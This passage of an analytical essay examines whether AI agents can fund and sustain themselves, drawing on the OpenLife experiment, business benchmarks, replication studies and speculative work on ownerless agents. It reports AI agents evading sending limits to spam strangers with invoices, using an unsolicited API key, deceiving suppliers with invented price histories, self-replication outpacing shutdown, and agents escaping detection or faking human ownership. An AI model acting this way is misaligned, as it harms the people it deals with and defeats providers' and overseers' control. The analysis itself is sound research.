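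This measure is weak evidence of independence. By the same rule, the emoji bot from the first section would count as entirely spontaneous as long as nobody wrote to it, because a timer triggers all its posts. In late April, the researchers had also replaced an instruction not to pursue self-preservation with a statement telling the agents that they were artificial life. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this change from behaviour that emerged on its own.

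OpenLife gives two explanations for the agents' lack of income. Their software was not yet good enough to sustain work they chose themselves, and the internet offers agents almost no way to earn because sign-up forms, phone checks and tests for human users keep them out. The paper also observes that a model that solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding problems whose solution would help it survive.

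The paper does not test how much each obstacle mattered. Sign-up barriers can't be the whole explanation, because the agents still earned almost nothing after people created accounts for them.

### Five ways of earning that failed

Sami's blog gives more detail about money than the paper does. The best-known figures come from samiopenlife, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. Sami wrote there that it had run for 79 days on $30 a day and had earned $50 from one contract in its second week, for building a program called Mention Guardian Bot. By its account, five other channels all failed within the first 40 days:

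| Channel | What sami tried | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| dev.to, a blogging site for programmers | Articles for about 30 days | The site banned the account and the API key stopped working |
| Zenn, a Japanese site for programmers | Articles | The site suspended the account |
| Qiita, another Japanese site for programmers | Articles | Rate limits made posting impractical |
| NEAR Agent Market, where agents bid for jobs | Bids on several jobs | Clients rejected every bid |
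| ClawGig, a marketplace for agents' services | A listing | No jobs came |

None of these channels had paid sami anything, so their failure removed only possible income. Two of them, NEAR Agent Market and ClawGig, never worked for sami.

Earlier posts suggest why. After four days, sami openlife (2026) reported in *What Happens When an AI Agent Tries to Get a Job* that each job on NEAR Agent Market had 17 to 29 competing bidders. Sami had also submitted four pieces of code for bounties worth $375 in total, against more than 30 rival submissions from other AI agents. Another marketplace, Claw Earn, offered only tasks that required at least 1,000 followers on X, and sami had none. *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (sami openlife, 2026) reported 35 views for sami's first 14 articles on dev.to.

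Sami then changed its approach. A personal essay had attracted more than 200 views, compared with three at most for its news summaries (sami openlife, 2026, *Week 1*). Sami wrote more about its own existence, moved to another blogging site, Mataroa, and eventually compiled the essays into the book that sold in June. Masumori and colleagues describe the same shift from mass posting to writing that only the agents could produce.

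### Which figures the paper supports

The paper contains no record of one agent's spending, so most of sami's figures rest on sami's own text.

| | Sami's posts | The paper |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $600 | $600 |
| Daily budget | $15 in May, $30 in June | $15 from 9 May |
| Total cost | $870 on day 58, $2,370 on days 75 and 79 | None given |
| Contract for $50 | In the second week | Not mentioned |
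| First book sale | $5 on 14 June | $5 in mid-June |
| Failed channels | Named, with reasons | Blocked channels and login failures, no names |

The total of $2,370 is almost certainly too high. It equals 79 times $30, so it looks like a daily budget multiplied by a number of days rather than a sum of bills. samiopenlife's *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost* gives the same total for 75 days. samiopenlife's *What $15 a Day Buys You* gives a total of $870 after 58 days, which is 58 times $15. If both totals were right, sami would have spent $1,500 in the 17 days up to day 75, or about $88 a day, far above both the $15 and $30 caps.

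The paper's funding figures and the 27 March starting date in sami openlife's *$600 to Live* (2026) allow a better estimate of sami's spending. By 13 June, the 79th day, sami could have spent $1,140, made up of its $600 and 36 daily payments of $15. *AI's Memory Tax* (samiopenlife, 2026) still put the cost at about $15 a day on 22 May. Even if the allowance had doubled to $30 the next day, the maximum would have been $1,470. Sami could have spent more only if the researchers provided money that the paper does not mention.

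Sami's early spending fits the lower estimate. It had $499 left after a week, so it was spending about $14.40 a day. At that rate, $600 would last just under 42 days, until 7 May, and the researchers began paying the allowance two days later.

The $50 contract is harder to check. The paper doesn't mention it, possibly because someone on the project arranged the work, so it wouldn't count as independently earned income. Or the agent may have been wrong about the contract.

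Sami's posts contain other errors. samiopenlife's *170 Essays, 1 Sale* dates the first book sale to 14 June, which was day 80 by the calendar. The paper calls it day 85, and samiopenlife's *What Vol.2 Is* calls it day 88. In samiopenlife's *What It's Like When the Numbers Jump*, sales rise from six to ten overnight, an increase of four, but the post then describes six new purchases. The payments that the paper confirms are safer to rely on than sami's totals.

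### How much income would have been enough

An agent's runway follows from three numbers:

runway in days = reserve ÷ (daily cost − daily income)

By sami's figures, an income of $50 in 79 days is 63 cents a day, which covers 2.1 per cent of a daily cost of $30. A reserve of $1,000 would last 33 days without that income and 34 days with it. If the true cost was about $15 a day, the same income covered just over 4 per cent of it and would make the reserve last three days longer.

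| Daily cost | Runway from $1,000 without income | Runway with 63 cents a day | $5 books needed a day to break even | Fall in cost needed at the same income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 33 days | 34 days | 6 | 98% |
| $15 | 67 days | 70 days | 3 | 96% |

Small increases in income therefore add almost nothing to the runway at this level. At costs of $30 a day, doubling sami's income would have added about a day. The runway lengthens sharply only when income comes close to costs. At costs of $15 a day, an income of $7.50 a day would double the runway to 133 days, and $13.50 a day would make it ten times its original length.

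Contracts would have covered costs faster than books. A $50 job every 40 hours would have covered costs of $30 a day, and one every 80 hours would have covered $15 a day. Sami reported only one such job in 79 days.

After four days, Sami miscalculated its break-even income. It wrote that it had to earn $24 a day, apparently by dividing the $540 it had left by the 23 days remaining. But that is how much it would have had to spend each day to use up the money by the deadline. It gave its costs in the same post as $12 to $15 a day, so earning that much would have been enough.

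Cheaper inference could also have closed the gap, but the cost would have had to fall from $15 to 63 cents. If the price of the same work halved every year, that would take about four and a half years. None of the retired commercial models in the earlier table was available for that long, so someone, or the agent itself, would have to switch models along the way.

The paper reports one saving of about the right size, but only for memory. Giving the model an index of everything sami remembered took 20,226 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per question, while searching the graph took 721, or 96 per cent fewer. A language model judged the answers to be at least as relevant, but the test covered only twelve questions. Sami also had to pay for writing, coding and browsing, and a better memory would not cut those costs by the same proportion.

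An agent can save more money by doing less. In sami's first days, a heartbeat woke it every five minutes through the night. It woke more than 40 times and spent about 85 cents, mostly to record that it was going back to sleep. That is about 2 cents per waking, so 63 cents a day would pay for 30 such wakings. An agent that woke once a day and did nothing could pay for its inference for years on a very small income, but it would earn that income only if people kept buying things it had already made.

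### Book sales after the paper

Sami's income grew during the summer. By 12 August it had sold eleven books for a total of $55, according to samiopenlife's *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*, an average of 92 cents a day since the first sale. If the allowance was still $15 a day, book sales covered about 6 per cent of it.

There were fewer customers than sales. In *What It's Like When the Third One Sells*, samiopenlife describes one reader who bought each of the first three volumes as it came out. On the morning sales reached ten, the purchases came in sets of three. An income that depends on a handful of readers can stop when they lose interest or have bought every volume.

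The sales also depended on a person. Masumori set up the files, payment processing and shop for the fourth volume because sami could not do so from within a session. The shop could then sell books without the agent, so if the allowance ended, sami would stop, but readers could presumably keep buying its essays until the shop or its payment account closed.

### Adapting without becoming self-sufficient

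Several of sami's setbacks resemble those that stopped much simpler programs. An API key that no longer worked and suspended accounts left it in the same position as the Twitter bots of 2023, and Qiita's rate limits had the same effect as Twitter's cap on free posts. A simple bot would have kept sending articles to dev.to or exited with an error, but sami had the advantage of being able to look for other places to publish, and it did.

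But sami could keep running while it looked because the researchers paid for its inference, whether or not any of these sites published its work. Without their money, it would have stopped in early May, about six weeks after it started, even though it had been trying new ways to earn since its first week.

Other people also supplied what the agent could not get for itself. When GitHub banned the agent's account on day 7, one collaborator set up a replacement server for its code within hours, and another gave it a rented machine on AWS. This shows that an agent with helpful colleagues can recover from losing a service, but it is a poor test of whether an agent could recover alone.

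Looking for replacements can lead an agent into mistakes that a bot limited to posting emojis cannot make. For example, liv received an unsolicited email containing an API key and used the key in a command before finding out whether the sender was genuine. Masumori and colleagues report no serious harm, and the agents began to record how much they trusted each contact.

The agents' extra abilities also created more ways for them to fail. Sami counted 52 failed alarms in its first week, and a new program for managing its memory immediately overwrote its working notes with a summary. The agents later designed a procedure for moving a copy of an agent to another machine if its host failed, but the paper describes no case of them using it.

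### How far the result carries

OpenLife tested six agents with one basic design, which the researchers kept changing during the run. All the models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones might earn more with the same tools. The study had no comparison group, such as agents with a steady supply of assigned jobs, which would have helped to distinguish a shortage of work from an inability to do it. Only sami's finances are known in any detail.

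Sami also told everyone it was an AI. GitHub may have banned it for that reason, or because its helper programs had submitted three code changes to one project within 20 minutes. According to sami, Dev.to and Zenn gave no reasons for their bans, and a person who published 14 articles in four days might have been banned too. An agent that didn't say it was an AI might have kept its accounts longer, but it would have needed something else to sell, since sami's readers were paying for essays about being an AI.

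## Whether capable AI agents could avoid these failures

Unlike a simple bot, an AI agent can read a retirement notice, rewrite its own code or look for paid work. To outlast its operator, it would have to earn enough to pay its bills, repair itself when something it relies on changes, and keep the accounts it needs. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents have become much better at running simulated businesses, but most still lose money running real ones and use accounts that people opened for them.

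### When an agent can fund itself

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, argue that software able to sustain itself without people is a near-term possibility. By their definition, an agent funds itself when

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a chosen period, such as a week. The costs over the same period are inference, outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts.

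An agent can meet this condition and still run out of money, because income arrives unevenly. Suppose an agent costs $15 a day to run and has a 35 per cent chance each day of landing a $50 job. Its expected income is $17.50 a day, which covers its costs. But if it starts with $105, it has a 5 per cent chance of landing no job in the first seven days and stopping. Qu and colleagues therefore expect such agents to hold reserves.

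Their evidence that agents can earn this much is weak. They cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, and a model, MiniMax M2.5, that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income running on that model would have about $32 a week left for other expenses. But the two figures come from different systems, and one good week is a poor predictor of later earnings. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, even leading agents completed only about 2.5 per cent of the work.

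Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sustaining agent exists yet, but they argue that an agent doesn't have to be good at every kind of work or always profitable. It could do one narrow job well and use little inference between jobs, although it would still have to pay for its server.

### Profits in a simulation

The best-known test of whether an agent can run a business is a simulated vending machine. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that went wrong, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and the models rarely recovered.

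In the current version of Vending-Bench, an agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee for its vending machine and trades for a simulated year. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. *Vending-Bench 2*, by Andon Labs, the company that runs the test, ranks GPT-6 Astra first, with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, which came second, and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's result.

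A high balance doesn't prove that an agent could fund itself, because the model also costs money to run, and Andon Labs plots that cost separately. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, which would cost $1,500 to $2,500 at a hypothetical price of $25 per million. The model also has to read earlier text before each of its 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If it read 50,000 tokens each time, at a hypothetical $5 per million, that would add $750 to $1,500. At these prices, the best models would easily cover their costs inside the simulation.

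The simulation also gives each agent a machine, a location, an email address and a steady supply of customers. Real businesses have to find most of these themselves.

### Losses in real businesses

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by an agent called Claudius. The shop lost money at first, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models, better tools and stricter procedures largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius research prices and delivery times before giving a customer a quote.

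Claudius still needed a lot of help. Staff checked its purchases, delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. They also rescued it from bad decisions, such as a contract to fix the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. Its customers were mostly employees of the company running the experiment, so it didn't have to find customers elsewhere.

Andon Labs later opened a shop for the general public. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a payment card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after about four months. Rent would account for about $30,000 of that. At the same rate of loss, the remaining $38,000 would last about ten more weeks, though some of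 the early spending was probably on one-time purchases. Luna also approved every request for time off, which sometimes left the shop with no staff and forced it to close.

Agents without a shop have done no better. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they used about $2,800 of inference, spent $360 on other things and earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself. Inference cost about $133 per agent per day, almost nine times the allowance that kept each OpenLife agent running.

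Three days is very little time to build a business, so the result is better evidence of costs than of what an agent could eventually earn. But in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, another real-money test, all 15 AI-run businesses have also lost money, $183 on average. Together they made 12 sales, and ten businesses made none.

Trading does not require an agent to find customers, which may be why Qu and colleagues include it among the ways an agent could earn money. In a contest in autumn 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 for just over a fortnight. Four lost money and two made a profit, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Together, the six lost 28 per cent of their starting money. The organiser said the models had limited information and few permitted actions, so better tools might have improved the result.

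### How well agents repair code

A recent test by VentureBeat, a technology publication, gives a rough idea of how often a model can fix a broken program. Playtech.ro's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports that VentureBeat planted five kinds of fault in a real program of about 8,400 lines. Each model received five error reports and had three attempts at each fault, and each attempt could include up to 70 steps, such as searching or editing a file.

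| Model | Successful attempts out of 15 | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | $89 | $8.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | $29 | $3.22 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | $10 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | $1 | $0.25 |

All four models fixed the simplest fault every time, but none fixed the hardest, in which two errors hid each other. This limits how much retrying can help. If each attempt had an independent two-in-three chance of success, three attempts would repair a fault 96 per cent of the time. In the test, each model failed to repair at least one of the five faults however often it tried. Allowing Opus 100 steps per attempt raised its score only from nine to ten.

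Repairs also cost money. Opus spent $3.22 for each success, which is about five days of sami's reported income in the OpenLife experiment.

An unattended agent would have a harder task in some ways. VentureBeat's models received a description of each problem, but an abandoned program may fail without producing an error that a person or agent would recognise. The planted faults were also in the program's own code. When a library or API changes, an agent has to find out what changed and adapt to it, which may not be possible. After Twitter withdrew bots' free permission to read tweets in 2023, no change to a bot's code could have restored it.

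An agent that edits itself can also cause new failures. Qu and colleagues propose that the agent test each change separately, monitor the results and restore the old version if something goes wrong. They acknowledge that how to do this reliably is unsolved.

### Accounts that need a person

An agent with enough money and skill may still be unable to open a bank account, because banks generally have to establish who their customers are, usually from official documents. Legal systems also do not currently treat AI software as a legal person, which is a human being or an organisation that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Somebody else therefore has to sign a lease or answer for a debt.

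The table shows what people had to do in some of the cases described so far.

| What the agent used | What a person had to do |
|---|---|
| Luna's shop | Sign the lease and provide the money and card |
| Bank and payment accounts in the Bottleneck Labs test | Set them up before the agents started |
| Goods for Claudius's shop | Check each purchase |
| X's developer API | Provide a verified phone number |
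| A cryptocurrency wallet | Nothing, because a program can create its own key |

New payment schemes remove some of this work. Qu and colleagues point to x402, which Automaton uses, and to Google's Agent Payments Protocol as ways for a program to authorise payments without a person. They also name OpenRouter, which sells access to many language models and accepts cryptocurrency.

But being able to pay a host does not help if the host refuses the customer. One hosting company banned PlebNet's program for fraud even though the program could pay in bitcoins.

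Keeping an account is usually easier than opening one. If a person completes the identity check at the start, an agent may only have to pay the bills and replace expired keys. However, the provider may ask for proof of identity again. A company can provide that proof even after the employee who set up the agent has left, but an agent registered to a person who has died would be unable to provide it.

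### The imaginary bot with a repairer

The imaginary bot from the first section had five dependencies and a 41 per cent chance of surviving a year. If an agent repaired nine out of ten failures, each yearly risk would fall to a tenth of its original value:

0.975 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.985 × 0.99 ≈ 0.92

The bot would then have a 92 per cent chance of surviving the year, and its median life would rise from about nine months to 8.6 years. The result depends heavily on the repair rate.

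| Share of failures repaired | Chance of surviving a year | Median life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 9 months |
| Half | 66% | 20 months |
| Two-thirds | 76% | 2.5 years |
| Nine in ten | 92% | 8.6 years |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 87 years |

The best model had a two-thirds success rate on VentureBeat's planted faults. If those faults were typical of the failures a bot faces, an agent would extend the bot's life by a few years at most. The calculation also assumes that each dependency fails at most once a year. If a repaired dependency could fail again within the year, repairing nine in ten failures would give a median life of 7.8 years.

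### Failures that switch off the agent

These figures assume the agent is still running when a repair is needed. If it runs on the same server as the bot, both stop when the host closes or a bill goes unpaid. If such an agent can repair nine in ten failures of the credentials, the API and the libraries, but no failures of the payer or the host, the bot's chance of surviving a year drops from 92 to 65 per cent, and its median life drops from 8.6 years to 19 months.

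If the agent solved half of its payment problems during the grace period, it would have a 75 per cent chance of surviving a year and a median life of about two and a half years.

The length of the grace period limits how many times an agent can try to fix the problem. An agent that tried once a day, with a 20 per cent chance of success each time, would need 11 days to reach a 90 per cent chance of solving it. Some hosts suspend unpaid services after seven days, and seven attempts would give the agent a 79 per cent chance. A longer grace period would not help if the fix required a document the agent did not have.

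Once a provider retires an agent's language model, the agent cannot work out why its requests fail. Ordinary code could avoid this by switching to another model on a list, or the agent could read the retirement notice and change the model's name while the old model still worked. An agent is therefore best placed to avoid failures with known dates, provided it checks for them in time.

Something outside a stopped program usually has to restart it. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a small neural network that recorded each of its steps on a test blockchain. It ran for 2.36 days but had to resume twice from the host computer. The blockchain prevented anyone from secretly replacing the network, but the operator could still switch it off or seize it.

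### Copies that fail together

An agent could protect itself by running copies on several hosts. If each copy had a 92 per cent chance of surviving a year and the copies failed independently, an agent with two copies would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of losing both.

Copies often share a model provider, a wallet or a mistake in their code, however. If a shared dependency had a 5 per cent yearly chance of failing beyond repair, the chance of losing every copy would look like this:

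| Number of copies | All independent | With a shared 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 5.0% |

Copies after the second add almost no benefit unless the agent removes the risk that all the copies share. To do that, it would need different model providers and separate wallets, and a person would have to open any accounts that require an identity.

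According to Qu and colleagues, a group of copies can survive only if agents create new copies faster than others shut them down. If each copy made another every 60 days on average but lasted an average of 45 days, a group of 100 would shrink to about 61 after 90 days. If the two numbers were reversed, it would grow to about 165.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has found that models are getting better at simplified versions of the tasks needed for self-replication, but cautions that success in these tests doesn't mean they could replicate under real-world conditions. New copies also cost money, so an agent that earns less than it costs can't win Qu and colleagues' race for long, however good it is at installing itself on another server.

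### Decay and enforcement

Repairing environmental decay does not provoke a countermeasure. If a library changes and the agent updates its code, for example, the library's developers have no reason to undo the agent's work. In enforcement, however, a provider acts against a program because of what it does or who seems to be running it, and may respond to a workaround with a stricter measure.

In the Bottleneck Labs test, for example, an agent called Quinn, which ran on the model Qwen 3.8, offered to check strangers' code and emailed them about the results. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, it bought a subscription from another provider, Mailjet, and sent 113 more messages before Mailjet temporarily blocked the account. It then sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350, because the payment company Stripe would email each invoice for it. After people complained about the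 spam, Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

Each of Quinn's first two workarounds was a successful repair if judged only on whether the messages got through, but they led to more complaints and finally to the end of the run. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of fixing each of three unrelated failures has a 73 per cent chance of fixing all three. If enforcement reduced its chances to 60 per cent on the second failure and 30 per cent on the third, its chance of getting past all three would be only 16 per cent.

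An agent's skill at making money can make enforcement against it more likely. In Andon Labs' simulation, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to mislead suppliers. Real suppliers could stop trading with such a customer or report it. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise revenue may find illegal work more profitable than legal work, even if its developer never intended this.

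Enforcement against abusive programs can also stop harmless ones. When Heroku withdrew its free plans because of fraud and abuse, it also stopped harmless programs whose owners had forgotten them.

### Whether providers would stop self-funding agents

Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies, platforms and governments could make such agents rarer by finding them and shutting them down, but could not rule them out. An agent could spread its copies across several companies and countries, and no single company could close its cryptocurrency wallet.

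Existing cases partly support both positions. Providers can act quickly once a program attracts attention. THCServers shut down one of PlebNet's test servers within a day, and GitHub banned sami in its first week. Providers are much less likely to act against a customer who pays and causes no trouble, as the many forgotten servers in data centres show.

A self-funding agent would therefore have the best chance if it could earn money without attracting attention. But the agents in the Bottleneck Labs test sent 2,797 emails to find customers, which is the sort of behaviour that providers look for. An agent with a few regular customers would be harder to spot, though no agent in the real-money tests has yet covered its inference costs this way.

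Providers could also watch for unusual patterns of automated server purchases and require proof that a human is present, as Qu and colleagues suggest. Simple tests for a human may not be enough, since Bottleneck Labs gave its agents a browsing service designed to get past them. Stricter identity checks might work better, but would inconvenience people who run ordinary bots.

### Agents whose operators have died

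*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers what would happen if an agent kept earning after its owner died or lost the keys that control it. It compares such agents to feral animals, which keep the abilities they had under human care but no longer have an owner responsible for them. Without anyone to notice or correct changes, an agent's behaviour could gradually drift from what its owner wanted.

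Hu and Fangting argue that an agent on a blockchain stops rather than dies when its money runs out, and that anyone can revive it later by adding money to its wallet. This would be an advantage over a program on AWS, which deletes an unpaid account's data 90 days after suspending the account. But a revived agent would still need a computer to run on and a language model that accepted its requests, and either could be gone by then.

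Even if nobody could delete the agent, others could refuse to deal with it. Hu and Fangting mention websites that remove it from their listings, data services that stop answering it, and companies that freeze its stablecoins, such as the USDC used in most x402 payments. A freeze could leave the agent unable to pay for anything.

They then imagine a technical standard from 2035 that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody does, a group of verified people votes on a new owner, and if the vote fails, the agent becomes common property.

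The paper also describes ways around its own rules. A thief could bribe officials to declare a living owner dead and then inherit the agent. Stricter checks would make this harder, but an agent could hire people to pass identity tests for it and name its own false identity as heir. It would then effectively own itself, though records would show a human owner.

This is deliberately speculative fiction, not a forecast. Hu and Fangting's main present-day example is Spore.fun, whose developers were still alive and maintaining it.
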